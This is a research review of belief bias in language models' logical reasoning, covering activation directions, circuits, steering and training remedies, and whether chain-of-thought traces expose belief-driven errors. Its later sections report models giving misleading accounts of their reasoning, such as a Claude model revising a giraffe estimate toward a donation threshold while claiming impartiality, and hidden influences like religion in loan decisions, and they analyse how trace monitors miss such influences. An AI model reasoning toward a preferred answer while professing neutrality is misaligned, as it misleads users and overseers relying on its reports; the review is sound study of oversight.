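With weak evidence, the reasoner gives the wrong answer the higher probability on both kinds of conflict item. If it answered "valid" with these probabilities, its content effect would be 0.49. With strong evidence, the content effect would be 0.13, although the reasoner's expectations about believable conclusions are the same. Those expectations are useful on the training text, but they fail on a test of belief bias because the testers deliberately make validity and believability independent.

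The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Imitation could explain why human-like fallacies make up a larger share of more capable models' errors, as Richardson and colleagues found, but so could the disappearance of careless mistakes. On the selection task, models often chose pairs of cards that people rarely choose, which is hard to explain as imitation, though this result depended partly on the scoring. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, Wang and Shi (2025) found that a problem's logical form and the probability of its text both help predict how well models reason about it. The second explanation would predict this influence of probability, but imitation could also produce it, since people may write more accurately about familiar things.

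Lampinen and colleagues propose changing what models learn from and seeing when the bias appears. One could, for example, train small models from scratch on two artificial collections of text:

- In the first, the writers judge every argument correctly, but most valid arguments have true conclusions. A model trained on it would have no errors to copy, so any belief bias would support the second explanation.
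- In the second, true conclusions are equally common among valid and invalid arguments, but the writers often endorse bad arguments for things they believe. Any bias would then have to come from the writers' errors.

Both models might turn out to be biased, since the two explanations are compatible. None of the studies discussed here has run this experiment.

### Finding directions for "valid" and "believable"

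Researchers can look for the bias inside a model, whatever its origin. A model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept may correspond to a direction.

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for two such directions in ten models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and Google's Gemma 3 family. They had each model judge syllogisms as valid or invalid and, separately, judge single statements as true or false. At each layer, they recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer. The validity direction is the difference between two averages:

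validity direction = mean activation when the model says "valid" − mean activation when it says "invalid".

The believability direction is the same difference, taken between "true" and "false" answers. The study calls believability "plausibility". The researchers grouped the activations by the model's own answers, whether or not they were correct, because they wanted to know how the model represents what it judges to be valid or true.

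Next, they tested whether these directions control the answers. They added the validity direction to the activation when the model was going to say "invalid", and subtracted it when the model was going to say "valid". This changed almost no answers in the early layers, but nearly all of them in some late layers. The believability direction had the same effect on judgments of truth.

The researchers then compared the two directions, using only layers where each could change more than 75% of answers. Their measure was cosine similarity,

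cos θ = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between validity and believability was between 0.48 and 0.64. (A figure caption puts the lower end at 0.53.)

For comparison, the researchers extracted directions from a task where the model judged whether a request was harmful and from another where it judged whether one term was broader than another. The second task used the same terms as the syllogisms. Similarity to the validity direction ranged from 0.10 to 0.13 for one task and from −0.17 to −0.12 for the other, so shared vocabulary and a choice between two answers alone don't explain the overlap between validity and plausibility.

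The two directions may also overlap partly because "valid" and "true" are both words of approval, so each direction contains a general signal for "this is correct". These controls don't rule that out, because "harmless" and "broader" are less similar in that way. A third control, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, would help show whether models confuse validity with truth specifically or tend to approve in general.

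### Does the overlap affect judgments?

The researchers also added or subtracted the believability direction while models judged whether arguments were valid, and this reversed many of their judgments. Adding or subtracting the validity direction likewise reversed judgments of truth. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where applying the direction for one judgment to the other changed more than 75% of answers. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it changed about half.

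This result adds less than it seems to. If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, moving an activation along one also moves it 60% as far along the other, so a large enough push towards "true" must also push towards "valid". The test shows that the overlap is big enough to change answers, but not that a model's beliefs normally affect its verdicts this way.

Better evidence comes from comparing models. Bertolazzi and colleagues used three wordings of the prompt, with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 60 combinations of model and prompt. They left out three in which small models ignored the instruction to reason. Across the other 57, a greater overlap went with a larger content effect. Their regression, leaving aside small differences between models, was

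content effect = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 (if the model answers without reasoning).

At a similarity of 0.6, this predicts a content effect of 0.26 without reasoning and 0.07 with it. The link with similarity was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its strength is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 0.557 coefficient runs from 0.10 to 1.01. It is also a correlation across only ten models from two companies, so something else about those models could cause both the similarity and the content effect.

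### Where belief enters the reasoning of a small model

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) studies how a model draws a conclusion, a step that comes before giving a verdict on an argument. It tested GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters, on incomplete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct next token is C, but B is also a likely continuation because "All A are B" already appears in the text.

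To find the parts of the model that prefer C, the researchers ran it on this argument and on a broken version in which the second B was a different letter, so that C no longer followed. They copied individual activations from the first run into the second and recorded which ones brought back the preference for C. The parts they found work in four stages:

1. Some attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another, find the earlier "A are" and favour B, the letter that came after it.
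2. Other heads detect that B occurs twice, once in each premise.
3. One head in the eleventh layer then suppresses B.
4. Later heads carry information about the letters to the end of the text, where C overtakes B.

Removing these heads weakened the model's preference for C, and keeping only these heads fully restored it. The circuit is therefore necessary and sufficient for arguments made of letters. It mistakenly repeats the first premise and then corrects the error by cancelling the repeated term, rather than applying a general rule of logic.

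When words replaced the letters, the circuit was still necessary. On its own, it was enough for arguments with true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." But it couldn't restore the model's performance on arguments with false premises, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." This shows that the model relied on something outside the circuit for these arguments, but it doesn't show that the model was biased. Kim and colleagues take the result as a sign that belief interferes through other attention heads. That reading is questionable, because removing heads that only got in the way should have helped.

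Next, in a more direct experiment, they swapped the argument's subject and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct word. The subject should not affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans", since the second premise already settles it. The average change was 0.00 with letters, but with words the preference fell by 0.66 on a logarithmic scale, roughly halving the odds of the correct word against the middle term. Knowledge about the subject evidently influenced the answer. The change varied widely (its spread was 1.27), and some of it may come from associations between words, such as "men" and "mortal", rather than a belief that men are mortal.

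GPT-2 Medium reasons poorly, with accuracy ranging from 4% to 84% across the 15 forms that are valid in modern logic. The circuit met all the researchers' criteria only for the four forms on which accuracy was above 60%. The researchers also found a compatible mechanism in Llama 3.2 1B and a variant of it in two small Qwen2.5 models. Llama completed 100% of arguments correctly when they used letters, 81% when the premises were true and 70% when the premises were false. The larger Qwen model completed 100%, 99% and 90% correctly. All of these arguments were valid, so the experiments cannot explain why a model accepts an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

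### Four remedies compared

Researchers have reduced the content effect by having models reason before they answer, by steering them (altering their activations as they run), and by training them further. The table includes results from *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and, in the last row, from the 2024 study of 12 open models by Bertolazzi and colleagues.

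| Remedy | Model | Content effect | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 → 0.096 | 81.6 → 94.6 |
| Chain of thought | Qwen3-14B | 0.213 → 0.014 | 86.5 → 96.7 |
| Debiasing vector | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 → 0.072 | 81.6 → 82.2 |
| Debiasing vector | Qwen3-14B | 0.213 → 0.043 | 86.5 → 96.7 (possible misprint) |
| Conditional steering | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.175 → 0.040 (different measure) | 77.8 → 92.6 |
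| Training on invented words | LLaMA-3 8B | 0.18 → −0.04 (valid arguments only) | 30.3 → 96.3 |

Only the first four rows are directly comparable. Valentino's group used a measure that, like SemEval's, partly reflects response bias. The last row comes from the harder task with nine possible answers. Its content effect is accuracy on valid arguments with believable conclusions minus accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

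### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking for a chain of thought reduced the content effect in nearly all of the ten models in the later study by Bertolazzi and colleagues. The average effect fell from 0.23 to 0.05, and every model became more accurate. The researchers told the Qwen3 models to keep their thinking concise, so long chains were apparently not needed for these short arguments.

The exception was Qwen3-32B, which had the smallest content effect before reasoning, 0.063, and a nearly identical one afterward, 0.064. Its accuracy still rose from 90.9% to 95.6%, mainly because it accepted fewer invalid arguments with believable conclusions. But after reasoning it rejected 13% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, slightly more than before. Its remaining errors still followed belief, which a user could not tell from the improved accuracy alone.

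Older models gained less from step-by-step reasoning. In the 2024 study, every model was told to think step by step, but most were still less accurate when a valid conclusion was unbelievable. The benefit therefore depends on how well a model reasons when prompted this way.

The paper reports two sets of results for Qwen3-14B with a chain of thought. The main table gives an accuracy of 96.70% and a content effect of 0.014, although the effect calculated from the table's four accuracies is 0.018. The complete table gives 98.47% and 0.017. These differences don't affect the conclusion, because the content effect is close to zero in every case.

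### Steering

Bertolazzi and colleagues computed their debiasing vector from the same activations as their two directions. They subtracted the average activation across all the true-or-false questions from the average across all the validity questions. Adding the vector should make the model's internal state more typical of judging an argument and less typical of judging a fact. The researchers multiplied the vector by 1.5 and added it at one layer, which they chose by comparing results across layers.

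In Qwen2.5-32B, this removed most of the content effect but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on belief. Chain-of-thought reasoning left slightly more bias in the same model but cut its error rate from 18% to 5%. For most purposes the second result is better, since a wrong verdict does harm whether or not belief caused it.

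The paper reports that the vector raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by ten points, to 96.70%. Its main table lists exactly the same accuracy for the model with a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought figure is the average of the four accuracies printed above it, so if one of the two figures is a copying error, it is probably the one for the debiased model. That figure was already in the first version of the paper, from October 2025. The match could be a coincidence, and the reported content effects differ (0.043 and 0.014). Until someone repeats the measurement, it is safer to say that the vector reduced Qwen3-14B's bias than that it made the model ten points more accurate.

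Valentino and colleagues built their vector differently, by subtracting the average activation before wrong answers from the average before correct ones. Adding a fixed amount of it greatly helped some models. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58% to 74%, and its content effect on their measure fell from 44 points to 6. But no fixed amount improved Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B. Pushing in one direction generally made models more accurate on valid arguments, and pushing in the other did the same for invalid ones. This suggests that the vector often changes how likely a model is to answer "valid" without improving its ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

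They solved this by choosing the direction of the push separately for each argument. They stored the model's activations for 2,400 training arguments, each labelled valid or invalid. For each new argument, the program found the most similar stored activations and pushed the model towards the label most common among them. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy by 15 points. It did little for Qwen2.5 3B, whose accuracy stayed at 85% while its content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2 points.

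The method works much like a second classifier that directs the model's answer. That classifier's only input is the model's own activations, though, so the method's success with Llama means the activations must have contained some information about validity that the model failed to use in its answer. But the classifier was trained on the same kinds of arguments it was tested on, so it may fail on other kinds.

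Valentino and colleagues tested how well the simpler, fixed version carried over to other tasks. On ProntoQA, a set of longer deductive problems, steering raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 53.6% to 56.4%, but lowered Gemma 2 9B's from 62.2% to 52.2%. Steering also raised Gemma's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 9% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–4% for the other two models. A steering vector that removes a model's bias on syllogisms can therefore damage its reasoning on other tasks.

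### Training on invented words

Further training changes the model permanently. Bertolazzi and colleagues (2024) trained two models on syllogisms made of invented words, so that belief gave no clue to the answer, and then tested them on syllogisms with real words. LLaMA-3 8B's accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions rose from 53% to 99%. Its accuracy on problems where the correct answer was "nothing follows" rose from less than 1% to 97%.

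Putting five worked examples in the prompt was much less effective. It narrowed LLaMA's gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions from 18 points to between 4 and 5, but the model still almost never answered correctly when no conclusion followed from the premises. This was true even when the examples had the same logical form as the problem and showed the right answer.

The smaller Pythia 1.4B also scored above 90% after training, but the score is misleading because models could give several conclusions, and an answer counted as correct if at least one was right. On problems with believable content, 74% of the trained Pythia's answers contradicted themselves, usually by combining "nothing follows" with a conclusion, compared with 0.3% of LLaMA's.

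The training may also have taught something narrower than logic. The models practised on all 64 pairs of premises, so they could have memorised which conclusions go with which forms. LLaMA's accuracy fell from 99% with two premises to 94% with three and 85% with four, even though the extra premises only made the chain of reasoning longer. The model without this training did far worse, falling from 45% to 32%. The study didn't test whether the improvement carries over to arguments in ordinary prose.

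*SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a related approach in which small models learned from a mix of ordinary language and logical notation. This reduced their content bias, but the best model scored 27.8 on the competition's combined measure, well below Li and colleagues' 44.9.

Training on invented words removes the link between belief and validity from the new training data, but it also gives the model a lot of practice with logical forms. In the Bayes example, either change would reduce the content effect, so the success of this training doesn't show where the bias came from.

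### Reasoning leaves the internal overlap in place

A chain of thought changes models' answers much more than it changes the two directions. Across the ten models, the content effect was significantly smaller with reasoning, but the similarity between validity and believability did not differ significantly (p = 0.625). The similarity may still differ between the two conditions, but the regression implies that it would have to fall by about 0.34 to reduce the content effect as much as reasoning does, and nothing in the results suggests such a fall.

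The Bayes example shows how both findings can be true. Reasoning could give the model stronger evidence about an argument's form without changing its expectations about believable conclusions. The activations of Qwen2.5-32B are consistent with this explanation. Without reasoning, many arguments lie close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", where a small effect of belief could change the verdict. With reasoning, the valid and invalid groups are more tightly clustered and farther from the boundary.

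Another possibility is that Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the overlap in the wrong place to see what reasoning does. They recorded activations only at the last token before the verdict. By then, a model that has written a chain of thought may have already stated its conclusion and only need to repeat it. In that case, any effect of belief would have to come earlier, as the model writes the chain. They call studying those earlier tokens a promising next step.

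If the overlap persists, the bias could return when a model reasons less. This has already been observed in models that answer with no reasoning at all. Qwen3-14B has almost no content effect when it reasons, but an effect of 0.213 when the prompt tells it to reply only "valid" or "invalid". Instructing a model to reason is not always enough. Qwen2.5-7B mostly skipped the reasoning with two of the three wordings of the instruction. Its content effect averaged 0.226 across all three wordings, compared with 0.147 for the one that got it to reason.

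For models that reason briefly, it is only an inference. None of these experiments varied the length of the chain of thought incrementally, and the Qwen3 results suggest that fairly concise reasoning can be enough for a two-premise argument. A longer argument might need more. Models also differ in how much they depend on reasoning, since Qwen3-32B had a small content effect without it. The models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, so the largest current models may behave differently.

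The inference matters because many services let users or developers reduce how much a model reasons to save time and money. A belief-bias test run at the highest setting is weak evidence of how the same model performs at the lowest. To check whether the setting matters, one could give a model the same balanced set of arguments at every setting people will use, confirm from the output that it reasoned when told to, and calculate the content effect separately for each setting.

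## Whether a chain of thought reveals a belief-driven error

Writing out a chain of thought usually makes a model's verdicts depend less on belief, but some of the remaining errors still follow belief. A reader can look for a mistake in the trace and try to tell whether the conclusion's believability caused it. The cause is harder to establish, because a trace can contain an obvious mistake without any hint of why the model made it. Knowing the cause still matters, because an error caused by belief will probably recur, while a careless slip might not.

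Consider this argument:

- Things with engines need oil.
- Cars need oil.
- So cars have engines.

The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because things without engines, such as bicycles, can also need oil. Belief might lead a model to accept the argument through an invalid step, a one-sided search, an influence that doesn't appear in the trace, or a combination of these.

### An invalid step that reads well

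In this invented trace, the mistake is in plain view:

> Invented trace: Everything with an engine needs oil, so needing oil is a sign of having an engine. Cars need oil. They must therefore have engines, and the argument is valid.

The first sentence turns "everything with an engine needs oil" into something close to "everything that needs oil has an engine". A reviewer can find the error by checking that each step marked "so" or "therefore" follows from the premises, or by rereading the trace with bicycles in place of cars, but may not do either if they already know that cars have engines.

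*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its tests of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The premises were that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds, and the conclusion was that no birds are cows. The argument is invalid because the premises don't rule out that some birds are cows. One model called it valid and explained that a bird can't be a cow "because a bird is not a mammal".

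That fact is true, and adding it as a premise would make the argument valid, but neither premise states it. The model in effect added it from its own knowledge and then judged the changed argument, despite instructions to ignore how plausible the statements were. A reviewer could catch this by checking where each fact in the trace came from. Maraia and colleagues report that such reasoning appears consistently when validity and believability conflict, but they don't count the cases.

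Model reviewers can make the same kind of repair. *LogicGraph* (2026), a benchmark of logical proofs, describes a proof in which the reasoning model QwQ-32B combined two facts to reach a conclusion without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language model judges accepted it. Accepting it was partly defensible, because the missing rule was part of the problem and the model had only failed to cite it. But a judge that readily fills gaps may not distinguish this case from the argument about cows, where the missing fact wasn't in the problem at all.

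### A search that stops at the believable answer

A trace can also mislead when nearly everything in it is true:

> Invented trace: I'll imagine a situation that fits the premises. Trucks, lawnmowers and cars have engines, and they all need oil. That includes cars, as the second premise says. Cars have engines in this situation, so the conclusion holds. The argument is valid.

The trace describes one situation in which the premises and the conclusion are all true, but contains no check of whether the premises could be true and the conclusion false. A reviewer has to notice that this check is missing. Comparing the trace with one for the same argument about bicycles helps. If the model looks for a counterexample when the conclusion is that bicycles have engines, but not when it is that cars have engines, believability has probably affected how thoroughly it searched.

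*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) gives human annotators a list of signs that a model may have reasoned backwards from its answer. They include explaining the chosen answer at length while neglecting the alternatives, expressing high confidence with little support, and changing earlier steps to fit the answer. These signs are worth checking for, but a sound explanation of an easy question might show some of them too.

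Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, recorded an unusually clear one-sided search. They asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the size of the estimate would decide whether money went to a good or a bad cause. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, which it gave as its answer. During these calculations, it repeatedly said that it was giving its honest estimate regardless of the donation.

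Each change was defensible on its own, since nobody knows exactly how many spots an average giraffe has. But every revision went in the same direction, and the model stopped revising once the estimate was on the good side of the threshold. A moral preference caused this error, not a belief about giraffes. A believable conclusion could similarly make a model stop checking once it gets the answer it expected.

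### Strong beliefs and shorter rationales

The most detailed evidence about how belief shapes the writing of a trace comes from Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. The researchers split the process into two stages, writing a rationale and answering from it:

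P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R),

where Q is the question, R the rationale and A the answer. Belief can interfere at either stage. It can affect which rationale the model writes, or how far the model follows the rationale once it is there.

The researchers approximated a model's belief with the probabilities it gave to the possible answers before it wrote any reasoning. They measured the strength of the belief by how concentrated those probabilities were, using entropy on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (no preference). For example, a model that gives 90% to one of five answers and splits the rest evenly scores about 0.29.

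The study tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, mostly on questions about everyday knowledge, and focused on Mistral's answers to one set of multiple-choice questions. When Mistral had a strong prior belief, its rationales were shorter and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives. They were also more likely to support the answer it had initially preferred.

To separate errors in writing the rationale from errors in choosing an answer based on it, the researchers had four other models read each rationale and vote on which answer it supported. As Mistral became more confidently wrong about a question, its accuracy fell, but its answers still matched its rationales fairly well. Most of these errors therefore arose while it was writing the rationale. A reviewer who checked only that the answer agreed with the rationale would miss them.

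Belief affected the second stage too. In another experiment, Mistral and OLMo each read the other's rationales for answers that the reader had not preferred. Depending on the model and the question set, the reader adopted the rationale's answer 38–51% of the time when its own belief was strong, and 57–83% when it was weak. A model can therefore read a good argument and still give its original answer.

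These results are suggestive, but they come from small models released in 2023 and 2024, none of them trained to reason at length. A confident model may also write less because the question is easy, which isn't a bias. The correlations between belief and the features of a rationale were calculated from averages over groups of questions, which removes much of the variation, so they are weak evidence about any single trace. The study included no syllogisms, and belief here meant a preference for an answer, which isn't quite the same as finding a conclusion believable.

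Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on newer models, but two later studies are relevant. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise a belief when new evidence goes against it. It found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, but extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. The bias therefore extends beyond the three models in the earlier study, though results from 7-billion-parameter models may overstate how strong it is in reasoning models.

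Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, studied three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. For each question, they forced the model to give 64 immediate answers to find its first guess, then let it reason normally. Across three sets of problems, traces in the half where the first guess was further from the final answer were 21% to 43% longer than those in the other half.

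Most of the extra length came after the model had first reached an answer, so the work some questions needed does not fully explain it. When the researchers removed the question from the 14-billion-parameter model's input as soon as the model had reached an answer, the rest of its reasoning shortened by 31% to 54%, with little effect on accuracy. They conclude that a first impression triggers extra checking when it conflicts with the reasoned answer.

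If the same thing happens with syllogisms, a model that reaches a conclusion it already believed will check its work less than one that reaches a surprising conclusion. The selective-scrutiny hypothesis makes a similar prediction about people. A reviewer could look for this by comparing the lengths of traces for matched arguments, such as the ones about cars and bicycles, because the length of a single trace reveals little.

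### An influence the trace never mentions

The third invented trace is the most formal of the three:

An invented trace reads, "The first premise relates engines to oil. The second relates cars to oil. Both premises contain the term 'need oil', which connects cars to engines. The argument is valid."

A careful reviewer can see that a shared term isn't enough to make an argument valid, but nothing in the chain of thought shows why the model made the mistake. The model may have accepted the argument because cars do have engines, or because it treats any shared term as connecting the other two. In the second case, it would also accept a parallel argument that bicycles have engines. Only its answer to that argument would distinguish the two explanations.

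Belief can also lead a model to the right verdict, and the trace might then contain a valid proof. A reviewer would find nothing wrong until the model was given an argument where logic and belief lead to different verdicts.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews evidence that chains of thought often omit what produced the answer. In one case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The chain of thought looked like an ordinary calculation, but analysis of its internal activity showed that the model had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

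In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences in models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program changed one attribute of an application at a time and recorded whether the model's decision changed. It reported the attribute as a hidden influence if its effect was statistically significant and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

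Claude Sonnet 4 was given two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other, and neither explanation cited religion. The model justified the rejection by saying that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and the approval by saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that version. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4% of the decisions that changed between versions.

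Most of the influences they found were similarly small. When the program flagged an attribute as a hidden influence on one model but not on another, the second model had usually cited it openly. Betley and colleagues also found large differences between models. In the giraffe task, Qwen and Gemini models often wrote that they were aiming for an estimate that would help the good cause, while Claude models more often wrote that they were unbiased.

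A model can mention a possible influence on its answer without acknowledging that the influence affected it. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user asking was considering an investment in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the investment was in OpenAI. The models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimates.

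Anyone who scores traces for belief bias would have to decide whether a remark such as "and cars do have engines, of course" is the reason for the verdict or only a comment on it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) drew a similar distinction for misleading cues in medical questions. Its monitor counted a cue as detected only if the trace showed that the cue had meaningfully influenced the answer. It didn't count a cue that the model brought up at the end to check an answer already reached on clinical grounds.

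### Incidental and instructed influences

Many tests of trace monitoring check whether a reviewer can detect behaviour that a model was instructed to produce. Nobody instructs a model to favour believable conclusions, so these tests may misrepresent how visible belief bias is. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, compared instructed and uninstructed behaviour in seven reasoning models.

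They first recorded a model's answer to an ordinary task and then added an irrelevant detail that might change it, such as a passing remark that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. In one version the detail was incidental. In the other, the model had instructions to act on it. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the trace and judged whether the detail had played a part. These are the percentages of changed answers in which it detected the influence (for ratings, of the conditions that shifted them significantly):

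| Task | Instructed | Incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 62 | 16 |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients and creative writing | 68 | 57 |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60 | 5 on average for six models, 75 for Grok 3 Mini |
| Choosing a software library | 94 | 93 |

The detection rate was 41 to 46 points lower for incidental influences than for instructed behaviour in two of the four tasks, 11 points lower in the ratings task and about the same in the coding task. A high detection rate for instructed behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a monitor will notice an influence nobody asked for.

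The researchers told the monitor exactly which detail to look for, an advantage that most reviewers lack. Its judgments agreed with human labels in 88% of 120 cases. A better monitor might still find more, especially if it could examine a model's internal activity. For the three Claude models, the monitor in this study had only summaries of the traces, which may omit useful information.

Unlike all these influences, belief bias comes from what the model learned in training. A reviewer could see the remark about the airline in the prompt and ask what effect it had, but would have to think of the fact that cars have engines without such a cue. A reviewer who shares that belief may not see it as an influence.

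### A true account can still mislead a reviewer

A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and monitorable if a reviewer can use it to detect a given behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence for one doesn't establish the other. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who entered the SemEval competition.) For example, the first two invented traces could be faithful accounts of bad reasoning, and a reviewer might still accept them.

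In their first study, three reasoning models analysed computer code for security flaws, and a jury of three OpenAI models graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Although the jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, it graded only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It graded 27 as partially correct and 3 as correct.

One of the three was about null characters, which mark the end of a text in the C programming language. The program measured a text with the function strlen, reserved enough memory for two copies, and wrote the copies with strcpy and strcat. The model claimed that a null character inside the text would make strlen's measurement too short, so the copies would overflow the memory. All three jurors accepted this claim, but both human reviewers rejected it.

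The model's explanation is only half true. The strlen function does stop at the first null character, but so do strcpy and strcat. Suppose the data consists of "cat", a null character and "dog". The strlen function counts three characters, so the program reserves seven bytes, three for each copy and one for the final null. The copying functions write "catcat" and a null, which is exactly seven bytes. A reader who checked only the claim about strlen would think the explanation was sound.

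The jury was slightly more useful than its result of 4 out of 34 suggests. If "partially correct" counts as a warning, the jury flagged 31 of the 34 incorrect analyses, but it also flagged 44 of the 102 correct ones. It labelled 18 of those 44 outright incorrect, so an analysis with that label was more likely to be correct than incorrect. The "correct" label was more informative, since 58 of the 68 analyses that received it were correct.

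The test also over-represented cases that monitors get wrong, so the jury might do better on an ordinary sample. A jury drawn from three companies was somewhat better at separating correct analyses from the rest. When the researchers required the original jury to quote evidence from the code, it made the opposite error and judged almost no analyses correct. Li and colleagues don't attribute all the jury's mistakes to a preference for plausible stories. Still, the study shows that a reviewer with all the relevant information can accept a coherent explanation that is wrong.

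Their second study had the opposite result. Models answered factual questions, some of which came with a claim that an expert favoured a wrong answer. A monitor that saw the trace, the final answer and the correct answer identified all 11 cases in which the claim had changed the model's answer and all 11 in which it hadn't. But the final answer was always the expert's in the first group and always correct in the second, so checking whether it was correct would have worked equally well without the trace. None of seven attempts established a specific place inside the model where the claim had its effect.

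The same problem would arise with belief bias. If a model accepts an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, a reviewer might correctly guess that belief was the cause without reading the model's chain of thought. To show that reading it helps, an experiment would have to compare reviewers who see the chain of thought with reviewers who don't.

### Reasoning that has to be written down

The best argument for monitoring traces is that models sometimes need them to reason. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Current models produce each token by passing information upward through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only through the text the model writes. When a calculation has too many consecutive steps for one pass, the model must therefore use the chain of thought as working memory. By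 default, people can understand what the model writes there, because it learned to write from human text.

Experiments support this argument. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) found that when three models had to answer immediately, they became less accurate as problems required more consecutive steps, but this did not happen when they wrote out their reasoning. According to Duzan and Stickland, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that hidden influences disappeared when a model needed multi-step arithmetic to act on them.

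Guan and colleagues (2025) likewise found the leading reasoning models fairly monitorable in a broad set of tests. According to Duzan and Stickland, these models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on a measure that multiplies the share of influenced cases a monitor detects by the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly clears. On the same measure, the scores for incidental influences in the later study were 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81 in the four tasks. These results don't contradict each other, because the two sets of tests differ in more than the type of influence.

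Korbak and colleagues' second reason for optimism is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. They consider this tendency less reliable than a need to reason in writing. They also acknowledge that a trace may contain only some of the reasoning behind an answer. They say a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the task doesn't require written reasoning.

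### Does this argument cover belief bias?

Models show belief bias even when they answer with a single word, so belief in a conclusion can evidently affect a verdict without any written steps. This is a serious problem for applying the argument here, because even when a model has to write out the logical work, belief can affect its verdict without appearing in the trace.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict the final answers of five small models from the models' activations just before they started to reason. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.96 for judging whether a statement about sports was plausible, and between 0.69 and 0.88 for judging whether a conclusion followed from premises.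 Judging conclusions had the lowest AUC of the four tasks in every model.

Models thus seem to assess plausibility before they write anything, but to rely more on the writing to assess validity. When a syllogism has a believable conclusion, the belief could therefore influence the model before it has worked out whether the conclusion follows. This is an inference from separate tasks, since the experiment didn't test arguments in which plausibility and validity conflict.

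When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards the wrong answer as it reasoned, the model sometimes invented facts to support that answer. In one trace, it stated that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other traces, it stated only true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. These traces resemble belief-biased syllogisms, and a reviewer who only checked the facts would miss the error. However, the push rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

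*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), which tested models on questions with supporting documents, also found that the models' beliefs before and after a chain of thought were highly correlated. The paper suggests that reasoning often rationalises the first belief, but the correlation would also be high if the first belief was usually well founded and the reasoning confirmed it.

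The argument from necessary reasoning still helps reviewers decide which verdicts to suspect. If a model can't reliably judge an argument's form without writing, then when it reaches a verdict by logic, some of that logic should appear in the trace. For example, a trace that mentions that a bicycle needs oil but has no engine contains a good reason to reject the argument about cars. A verdict deserves more suspicion if its trace contains no such reasoning.

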